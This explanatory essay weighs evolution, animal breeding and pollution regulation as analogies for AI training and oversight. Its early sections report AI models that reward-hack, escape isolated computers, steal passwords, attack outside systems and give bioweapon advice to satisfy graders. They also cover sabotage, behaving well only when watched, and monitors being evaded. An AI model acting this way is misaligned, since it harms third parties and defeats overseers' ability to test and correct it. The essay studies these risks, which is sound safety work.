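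In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found much more serious misbehaviour than Yudelson and Ivanov did. At Anthropic, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its isolated computer, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It did this even after describing the systems as real. To satisfy an automatic grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

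The same model behaved well, however, when there was no obvious grader. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. It seems to have pursued little beyond a high score on the task at hand.

This result fits the argument from evolution poorly. Humans ended up with drives that had once correlated with reproductive success, whereas this model pursued something very close to its training target. The target itself was wrong, because the environments rewarded cheating as well as honest work. The better comparison is Hanoi's payment for rat tails, where residents also did exactly what the rulers paid for. Betley's result fits the evolutionary argument better, since nobody had rewarded the models for saying that humans should be enslaved. MacDiarmid's result also fits better if the model's sabotage earned no reward in training.

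### How well retraining works

Developers have had some success in correcting such problems. Yudelson and Ivanov report that three measures worked in MacDiarmid's experiment: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. The last involves telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with being bad in general. Anthropic also improved Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. In tests, an early version forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic reports that extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the final version, though more common than in earlier models.

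Selection had no such means of repair. But retraining works only on problems that developers find, and finding them has become harder. Qi and colleagues write that ordinary tests of behaviour would hardly have revealed their model's misalignment. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Recent models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. A good result may therefore mean that the model behaves well, or only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. The mazes with red doors left the same ambiguity, but about colour rather than the presence of an observer.

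### The version that survives

None of these objections refutes the more modest claim that training a system on a target does not guarantee that it will adopt the target as its goal, and that the difference may stay hidden until conditions change. One answer in the online discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* calls evolution "a perfectly fine example" of this point, and adds that other examples or arguments would also work. The red doors and Betley's experiment are both examples that don't involve biology, and Betley's experiment used real language models.

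The human case does not establish the stronger claim, that learned goals will almost certainly end up far from what developers intended. Humans are a single example, and they developed proxy goals partly because they did not know the target and nothing corrected them. Neither need be true of AI. The experiments do not show how large the gap usually is either. Rewarding a model for cheating led to sabotage in one laboratory and to almost nothing beyond cheating in another, and the researchers can only partly explain why. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about much more capable systems, especially if those systems can recognise and outwit their tests. But that argument needs evidence about AI training and inspection, because no developers were inspecting humans as they evolved.

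## Does human evolution predict a sudden jump in AI ability?

Humans have had roughly the same brains for 100,000 years. They made stone tools for most of that time and invented farming, physics and nuclear weapons only in the last small fraction of it. Some writers expect AI to progress similarly, with steady gains followed by a sudden jump. If they are right, developers may have little time to use the tests and corrections that evolution lacked.

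### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares gave this prediction its usual name, the "sharp left turn". In a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Soares guesses that some team's AI will at some point generalise far beyond its training and master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He also guesses that it won't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans didn't need generations of selection for rocket engineering to reach the moon.

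Soares also predicts a loss of control. He expects the properties that had kept the AI safe to fail at the same moment as the jump in ability, because they were shallow all along. He again draws his evidence from humans, who didn't start pursuing genetic fitness when they became able to reason about it.

Yudkowsky argues that abilities would carry over when goals do not, because reality corrects false beliefs. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, and training then repairs whatever produced them. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that fits every training task.

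### What culture changed

Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, nearly everything a generation learns dies with it, and selection changes genes very slowly. Humans escaped this limit when they began to pass on through culture much of what they learned.

Even if culture preserves only one in 10,000 of the 1.2 billion updates a brain makes per generation, that is about 120,000 updates for each step of natural selection. Pope rounds this and says culture is 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On his account, individual brains improved smoothly, but the amount of learning they passed on to later generations changed suddenly.

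AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run that keeps what it learns, rather than millions of small runs whose results are deleted. New models often start from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering all the computing power used on earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

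For the human jump to recur for the same reason, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

- create an inner learning process whose objective doesn't mention human values
- give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process
- let it run without supervision or limits

He thinks this is so inefficient that no sensible developer would do it, even one who cared only about ability. One commenter suggested that reasoning models now come close to this, since they may write an extremely long chain of thought before training adjusts them. Another replied that developers can train on the content of the reasoning as well as the result. The model also keeps what it knows about human values from one problem to the next, whereas a newborn animal starts again.

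Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly in other ways. AI systems might speed up AI research, or gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than people can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study beforehand, because weak versions already exist.

He also expects safety methods to keep working. He compared eight of them with eleven recent advances in AI and predicted that no advance would conflict catastrophically with any method, although methods for reading a network's internals may not transfer to a new kind of network. He worries more about AI systems that choose their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data and repeated rounds of choosing it could have unexpected results.

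### Is an explained case still evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from history, because the exact cause of a past event rarely recurs. He imagined a different past, in which civilisation developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argued that anyone who knew of such a history would surely think a sharp left turn in AI less likely, so the real history must make it more likely.

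Pope answered in terms of probability. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Take the theory that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns, and suppose someone gives it a 50% chance before considering human history. If the theory makes the human jump certain, the result depends on how likely the jump was without it:

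- At 5%, the person should now give the theory a 95% chance.
- At 95%, because culture would have caused the jump anyway, the person should give it only about 51%.

Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way. He says a steady history, like the one Mowshowitz imagined, would overturn nearly everything he believes about how optimisation processes gain abilities.

Mowshowitz seems right that human evolution is some evidence for a sudden jump in AI ability, but Pope could still be right that it is very weak evidence. That depends on how completely culture explains the jump in human ability. Other animals also learn from one another, yet none has built a civilisation. Pope's explanation is that what they can pass on soon reaches a limit, so each generation gets only a fixed advantage, whereas human culture keeps growing. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why human culture could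 keep growing. If the reason is a mental ability that AI still lacks, AI might advance suddenly when it acquires that ability.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has explained only part of human progress. Besides producing and transmitting ideas, people have to select the good ones, since a culture would otherwise fill up with nonsense, and then keep building on them.

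Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without new data, but it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won each game. Software that checks formal proofs can give AI similar feedback in mathematics. Human mathematicians built their subject without such software, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. People also use discernment in law, business and military strategy, where no program can check the answers.

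In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models had some discernment but could not accumulate its results. A person who notices that a belief is mistaken can drop it permanently, whereas a model could drop it only within one conversation, unless its developers trained it again.

To show what might happen once AI can accumulate knowledge by itself, Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants humans to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them brains that learn and sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves for 100,000 years. Ev stands for AI developers, as the designer did in Byrnes's earlier analogy.

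When Ev returns, some people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and others are exploring video-game landscapes without leaving the house. Her earlier creations, such as wasps and trees, surprised her mainly when something outside them changed, such as the climate, whereas humans transformed their own surroundings through invention. Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more, so he rejects the idea that the human jump was a single event that ended once culture began.

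This version of the argument doesn't rely on the billions of lost lifetimes that Pope considers crucial. But Ev is fictional, and Byrnes admits that we can give her any goals we like, so her disappointment is not evidence. Pope had also rejected attempts to save the analogy by putting programmers in evolution's place, because programmers make their choices for different reasons.

The story's most important assumption may be that Ev goes away. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) describes her absence as slack in the process, and attributes the danger to how loosely a learner is supervised. Ev set the drives and then gave up both inspection and the power to stop what she had started, but AI developers don't have to give up either.

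Byrnes doubts that staying to supervise will be enough. People could approve every discovery before an AI builds on it, which is close to how they used AI when he wrote, but an AI that runs a company has to work out things that nobody predicted. Pope and others hope that good motives will last without such close supervision, because people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to create a super-plague can still be firmly against creating one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody has yet invented. Byrnes replies that its motives would have to survive repeated, drastic changes in its ideas and options, and that there is no precedent for this. He leans pessimistic, "although who knows".

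### How quickly AI has advanced

The record of AI progress is more direct evidence about speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

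The pace has increased gradually. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days, so progress on this measure is roughly twice as fast as the historical rate. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a leap in 2025, when companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but found no very large jumps.

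A single release can still look like a sudden jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. However, the margin of error for the later model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

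The curve's smoothness also depends partly on the units. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

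What Byrnes calls discernment appears to be improving more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Byrnes's view that AI doesn't yet have the full human ability, but they don't show that it will gain the rest suddenly.

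AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Pope thought it might. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

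A doubling of speed is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 that Pope attributes to culture. But if AI research accelerates much further, Pope's distinction may matter little in practice. Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that many fast copies of a human-level AI researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude, whatever caused the human jump.

### Speed and control

The record so far counts against the most dramatic version of Soares's prediction, in which one team's system suddenly leaps far ahead, but it cannot rule out a later jump. Byrnes expects one when AI begins to learn by itself in an open-ended way, and wouldn't expect to see it in the curve before then, so his view is difficult to test in advance.

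One commenter on his review argued that gradual progress is reassuring anyway, because developers can learn from each generation of models and fix the problems they find before the next. How much they can learn depends on how long each generation lasts. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. A safety method that took a year to develop and test would have to work on AI that can handle tasks ten times as long as when development began.

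Control can also fail without any jump in ability. A monitor may work until gradually improving models become just good enough to evade it. The Claude break-ins of 2026 happened while time horizons were rising along a fairly smooth curve. Anthropic could respond to them afterwards, whereas Soares predicts a failure that developers could not correct.

A sudden gain in ability would be much less dangerous if a model's good behaviour carried over to its new abilities. Pope's comparison of safety methods with technical advances is some evidence that it would, but Mowshowitz objected that all the models involved were of similar ability. A better test would let models learn for long periods with little supervision, in a secure setting, and check whether they still behave well as their abilities grow.

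## How far breeders and doctors can direct evolution

Breeding is a better guide to how well supervision works than human evolution, which nobody supervised. For thousands of years, farmers have chosen which animals and plants reproduce. Milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and has doubled again since, partly through breeding. Breeders can change a trait a great deal in the direction they want, but they have had less success in changing only that trait.

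### What the breeder's equation predicts

For selection on a single trait, *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives what biologists call the breeder's equation:

change in z̄ = h² × S.

Here z̄ is the trait's mean, and S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds that of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit. If sheep average 4 kilograms of wool, the chosen parents average 5 and heritability is 0.4, then the offspring should average 4.4.

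Traits seldom come singly. One gene may affect several of them, and genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together. The geneticist Russell Lande therefore extended the equation to any number of traits:

change in z̄ = Gβ.

Now z̄ is a list of means. β is a list of selection gradients, each of which measures how much relative fitness rises with one more unit of a trait while the others stay the same. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances, and takes the place of M in Frank's formula for learning. With two traits, the equation becomes

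change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses this equation to separate each trait's direct response to selection on the trait itself from its indirect response to selection on other traits.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a correlated response, that both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. If a breeder selects only for trait 1, with a gradient of 0.2, trait 1 rises by 0.2 per generation and trait 2 by 0.1. After ten generations at this rate, trait 2 has risen by one standard deviation, even though the breeder never selected for it.

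To hold trait 2 constant, the breeder has to select against it with a gradient of −0.1, which reduces the gain in trait 1 from 0.2 to 0.15. The loss grows steeply with the covariance. When both variances are 1 and the covariance is r, holding trait 2 constant leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the original gain. At r = 0.9 that is 19%, so trait 1 rises by only 0.038 per generation. At r = 1, trait 1 cannot change at all.

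Breeders can make this trade-off only if they know that trait 2 exists and can measure it in the animals they are choosing from. Otherwise, they can't select against it.

The equation can also be wrong. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* applied it to medaka, a small fish, in lines selected for larger or smaller bodies. The calculation even allowed for chance genetic changes as large as those expected in a population of about 25 breeding fish. The line selected for large size grew larger, but the line selected for small size did not shrink. G is estimated from past generations and may not describe the next ones.

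### The Siberian foxes

The best-known experiment on correlated responses began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes. Many domestic animals have features that are rare in their wild relatives, such as floppy ears and white patches. Charles Darwin had noticed this pattern, which biologists now call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that selection for tameness produced all of these features.

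Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms, according to *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019). The breeders put a hand into each cage and chose the foxes that reacted with the least fear. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* reports that the breeders first removed fearful and aggressive animals and later selected for friendliness. Only about 5% of males and 20% of females became parents, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*.

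The foxes' behaviour changed within about ten generations. The tame strain now has around 300 breeding animals, which seek out people and play with them much like puppies. The researchers also described floppy ears, curled tails, white patches, a longer breeding season and, later, shorter and wider faces. The usual account is that selecting for one trait turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations.

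But the foxes weren't wild. Lord and colleagues traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. A Canadian promoter of the industry sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Researchers examined the maternal DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment, and all of them had Canadian ancestry. The island's breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and some of the island's foxes had floppy ears. A photograph from 1922 shows a breeder there holding a calm fox in his arms.

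Lord and colleagues also collected the few published frequencies from the experiment itself:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears hardly distinguish the two populations. White patches and curled tails became more common, but most tame foxes have neither. Both populations descend from few animals, so chance could have produced even large differences between them. If white patches come with tameness, the tamest foxes in the selected line should be the most likely to have them, but nobody has reported this. The longer breeding season may be a more direct effect of tameness, because chronic stress suppresses reproduction in captivity. An early report from the experiment found that foxes that became more fearful with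 age stopped breeding early in the season.

Biologists still disagree about how much of the syndrome is real. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but consider the tests too restrictive, because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons behind such claims are invalid. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from domestic horses. *The domestication of the larynx* (2024) still treats the foxes as strong evidence, and adds that selecting rats for tameness also produced changes that nobody had selected for. But when geneticists mapped the relevant genes in tame rats, they found no genetic link between white spotting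 and tameness. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) proposes a different cause.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about the foxes' appearance, but nobody disputes that Belyaev got the tameness he selected for. He got it fast because the foxes already varied in tameness. When he tried the same selection with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity, and he abandoned the experiment.

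### Muir's hens

Egg farming offers a clearer case of an unwanted response. Breeders had long selected the individual hens that laid the most eggs, or the cockerels whose daughters did, and egg production rose. But a hen in a shared cage can also gain food and space by bullying the others. The highly productive strains became so aggressive that farmers had to trim the birds' beaks or house them separately to stop them pecking one another to death.

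In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began selecting White Leghorn hens by the cage. He housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports these changes between the second and sixth generations:

- annual deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%
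- average survival rose from 169 to 348 days
- eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone, 9.1% of which died. Muir therefore concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would save few more lives.

His unselected hens lived in single cages, so comparing them with the selected hens cannot show how much of the fall in deaths was due to better conditions in the shared cages over the years. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, describes a separate comparison in which selected, unselected and commercial hens with intact beaks were kept in cages of 12. At 58 weeks of age, deaths stood at 20% in the selected line, 54% in the unselected line and 89% in a commercial strain. These figures suggest a smaller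 effect of selection than the drop from 68% to 8.8% does, but still a very large one.

Lande's equation accounts for the result if one treats a hen's effect on her neighbours as a second trait. Suppose a gene makes a hen lay ten more eggs a year but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay two fewer. A breeder who selects hens by their individual egg counts will favour the gene, because its carriers lay more than the others in their cage. Yet each carrier reduces the cage's total by six eggs (10 − 8 × 2), and once every hen has the gene, every hen lays six fewer than before. This is the selfishness example again, with a breeder doing the selecting. The breeder can overlook the damage even with accurate records, because it appears in the figures of other hens.

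Experiments in other species fit this explanation. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers selected quail for body weight while restricting their food. They selected one line only on each bird's genes for its own weight, and the other also on the bird's effect on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the first line was no heavier and deaths in it had increased, while the second had gained about half a gram per round. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports similar results in Arabidopsis, a small plant whose leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals.

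Yudkowsky, writing about the hens in 2007, concluded that a breeder gets only the particular kind of evolution that the selection rules create. His other example was the energy company Enron, which each year fired the tenth of its staff with the lowest individual results and paid its top performers very well. Employees could improve their own figures by cheating or by undermining colleagues, and the company collapsed. One reader objected that this was an ordinary case of bad incentives, which needs no evolutionary theory. That seems fair, since Enron's traders knew how the company scored them and acted on it. The hens are more surprising because they know nothing about egg counts. Selection on a badly chosen measure produced behaviour that exploited the measure, though no hen intended to exploit it.

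Muir solved the problem by changing what he measured, without having to select harder or understand the genetics of aggression. But he knew he needed to change something because hen deaths are easy to count.

### Slowing down unwanted evolution

Farmers and doctors also face evolution they would rather prevent. They cannot choose which insects or cancer cells reproduce, but they can change the conditions in which the insects or cells compete.

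Bt crops, which farmers have grown since 1996, contain genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants poisonous to certain insects. Any insect that can survive the poison has the crop almost to itself, so resistance should spread fast. To slow it, American regulators required many growers to plant refuges, which are areas of ordinary crop where susceptible insects survive.

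A calculation shows why refuges can work. Suppose an insect needs two copies of a gene variant to survive on the Bt crop, and one in 1,000 copies of the gene is that variant. One insect in a million is then resistant. If farmers plant Bt in every field, only these insects survive, and the whole next generation is resistant. If a fifth of the area is refuge, susceptible survivors outnumber resistant ones by about 200,000 to one. Nearly every resistant insect therefore mates with a susceptible one, and their offspring have only one copy and die on the Bt crop. The variant's share rises only from 0.1% to 0.1004% in one generation, and would take about 250 generations to reach half.

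The method depends on a poison strong enough to kill insects with a single copy of the resistance variant. If half of these insects survived on the Bt crop, the variant's share would triple in the first generation and pass 50% in the seventh, even with the refuge.

The record is mixed. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed the first 25 years of monitoring, counting each combination of a pest, a toxin and a country as one case. Resistance had made the crop less effective in 3 cases by 2005 and in 26 of 73 by 2020. In 30 of the 73, the insects were as susceptible as ever. The pink bollworm, a moth that attacks cotton, remained susceptible for years in Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, and became resistant in India, where most did not. The theory predicts this contrast, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the two places differ in many other ways.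 India's experience also shows a practical weakness of refuges, because a farmer who plants one loses some of the crop to insects while everyone in the region shares the benefit.

Adaptive cancer therapy uses a related idea. A drug that kills most of a tumour's cells leaves the resistant ones without competitors for space and nutrients. Robert Gatenby of the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida proposed that when doctors cannot cure a cancer, they should leave many of the cells the drug could kill alive to hold the resistant ones back. His team tested this in 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. The men took the drug abiraterone until PSA, a substance in the blood that tracks the tumour's activity, had fallen to half its starting level. They then stopped taking the drug until PSA had returned to its starting level, and repeated the cycle.

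In results from 2022, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in the men on adaptive treatment, compared with 14.3 months in 16 similar men who took the drug continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months against 31.3, and the adaptive group was off the drug for almost half the time. These differences are striking, but the groups were tiny and not randomised. A randomised trial of about 1,500 men, which reported in 2013, gives some reason for caution. Median survival was 5.8 years with continuous hormone treatment and 5.1 years with scheduled breaks. Gatenby's team replies that the older schedule began with months of uninterrupted treatment, which would have killed most of the competing cells before the first break. Researchers have since started ANZadapt, a randomised trial of the adaptive method.

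Even in the best results, most of the cancers eventually progressed. Refuges and adaptive therapy delay resistance by using less of the poison or drug than would work best in the short run, and both require someone to keep measuring and adjusting for as long as the process continues.

### Is AI training closer to breeding?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy and supports a much more tentative conclusion. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), and expects that they would quite likely turn out that way across the range of behaviour humans now show. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme at every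 stage, he thinks it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. One commenter, who agreed with most of the essay, was unsure what to expect from such a programme.

The foxes fit the first part of this prediction well. Dogs do too, according to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be even better at producing what a designer wants, since it doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. A developer can also train a model on ideas that no breeder could put into a dog's genome, such as a written account of how the model should behave.

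But according to the same essay, a dog's friendliness would probably not be safe in a far more powerful animal. Superintelligent dogs might replace humans with better owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human does. People who bred dogs for companionship had no reason to select against a preference for such owners, because no dog could act on it.

A second difficulty is correlated responses, in which selecting for one trait changes others. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Training can have similar side effects. Betley's models, for example, learned to write insecure code and began giving malicious advice. Researchers have begun to measure correlated traits in language-model agents. Some sceptics of Christiano's comparison add that a breeder starts from a familiar animal, whose traits vary within known limits,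 whereas a model could differ from its developer's expectations in many more ways. Others reply that developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and that training tends to find simple solutions over strange ones. This tendency helps only if the simplest solution that fits the examples is also the one the developer intended.

A more serious objection is that no breeder has had to judge an animal that understood more than the breeder did. Putting a hand into a cage was a good test of tameness because the foxes did not know its purpose. Christiano himself accepts that, at some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would perform well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. Selection for good behaviour would then stop favouring good motives over bad ones. Muir's method would also have failed if his hens had behaved peacefully only while he was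 counting.

His answer is that the supervisors can improve along with the systems they supervise. He sees no need for a large jump from training weak systems to trusting very strong ones, because developers can keep training as ability gradually rises. In his breeding programme, too, the friendliest and smartest members of one generation choose the next. This would keep the gap in understanding small, but each generation's supervisors would be products of the selection they continue. If one generation only appears friendly, it will choose its successors by its own standards, and the people who began the programme may not be able to tell.

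Christiano is right that training resembles breeding more than it resembles natural selection. The record of breeding is encouraging where people could measure what mattered, notice unwanted changes and alter the rules, but it offers no examples of success without those conditions. The comparison also applies only while people decide which AI systems to copy. *The Selfish Machine* doubts that selection will make supervised AI selfish, but accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

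## How far governments can direct markets

Unlike a breeder, who decides which hens reproduce, governments seldom decide which firms grow, but they can change what is profitable. The textbook method is a tax on harm that prices don't reflect. Economists call it a Pigovian tax after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920.

### A tax equal to the harm

Suppose competing factories make a product for 20 per unit, and each unit does 30 worth of harm to people nearby. Buyers differ in how much they want the product, and the qth unit sold is worth 100 − q to its buyer. Without a tax the price is 20, so sales continue until 100 − q = 20, at 80 units. The last unit is then worth 20 to its buyer but costs 50 including the harm. Sales should stop where 100 − q = 50, at 50 units. A tax of 30 per unit raises the price to 50 and so reduces sales to 50 units. The product's total value to buyers, minus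 production costs and harm, rises from 800 to 1,250.

The government needs to know the harm to set this tax, but not what the product is worth to anyone or what it costs to make. If the production cost rose to 30, sales would fall to 40, the new efficient quantity, without any change to the tax. Buyers and firms still use the scattered knowledge that Hayek described, and the government changes only the target.

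### Prices and quantities

A government that knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result by capping output at 50 units. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which method is better when the government is unsure of firms' costs. Take cleaning up pollution as the product. Suppose each extra unit of clean-up costs c more than the last and brings b less benefit, and let σ² be the variance of the government's error about the cost of an extra unit. The expected advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity is then roughly

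σ² × (c − b) / (2c²).

For example, suppose c is 2 and an extra unit costs either 10 more or 10 less than expected, with equal probability, so σ² is 100. Firms that face a fixed price will clean up five fewer units than planned if the cost is higher and five more if it is lower. If every unit brings the same benefit (b = 0), this adjustment is exactly right, and the price is better by 25. If the benefit of each extra unit falls steeply (b = 4), the adjustment does more harm than good, and the fixed quantity is better by 25.

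Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest aircraft, but perhaps too few of them, so it is better to order the number needed.

Economists who apply this reasoning to greenhouse gases disagree about whether a price or a cap is better. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price yields several times the expected net benefits of a cap. Warming depends on the total stock of gas in the air, so emitting a little more or less in one year matters little. But Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, finds that capping emissions with permits is better if regulators cannot assign probabilities to how steeply costs rise.

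### Trading sulphur dioxide

A government can cap total pollution without fixing each firm's share. If firms can trade permits, those that can cut pollution cheaply will cut more and sell their spare permits to the others. The best-known test of this idea was the American programme to reduce sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain.

Earlier regulation had helped to cause acid rain. In the 1970s the government limited how much sulphur dioxide the local air could contain, and power companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys. Local air improved, but the gas came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

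A 1990 US law limited total sulfur dioxide emissions from power stations. Power companies needed an allowance for each ton they emitted. The rule covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000. Companies received allowances free and could sell them or save them for later. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and the fine for each ton without an allowance was $2,000. Nearly every company complied. Between 1990 and 2004, emissions from power stations fell by 36%, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, even though the stations generated 25% more electricity from coal. In 2007, emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons.

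The trading programme caused only part of the early reductions in emissions. Congress had freed the railways to set their own rates by 1980, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. Many power stations would have switched to this coal even without the programme. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two-thirds to the programme.

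The savings from trading are also uncertain. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates ranging from 15% to 90% of what more rigid rules would have cost. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) used power stations' actual choices in 2002 to estimate a saving of about $200 million that year, compared with a uniform limit on emission rates. Earlier forecasts were $784 million and $1.92 billion a year. Chan and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, partly because it leaves out the value of keeping allowances for later.

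They also found that trading moved emissions from the thinly populated West to the East and Midwest, where more people breathed them. Damage to health in 2002 was $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, higher than if every unit had kept to its own allocation. This figure covers a different set of power stations from the earlier one, so comparing the two doesn't show that trading did more harm than good. But the harm from a ton of gas depended on where a company emitted it, and an allowance covered one ton anywhere.

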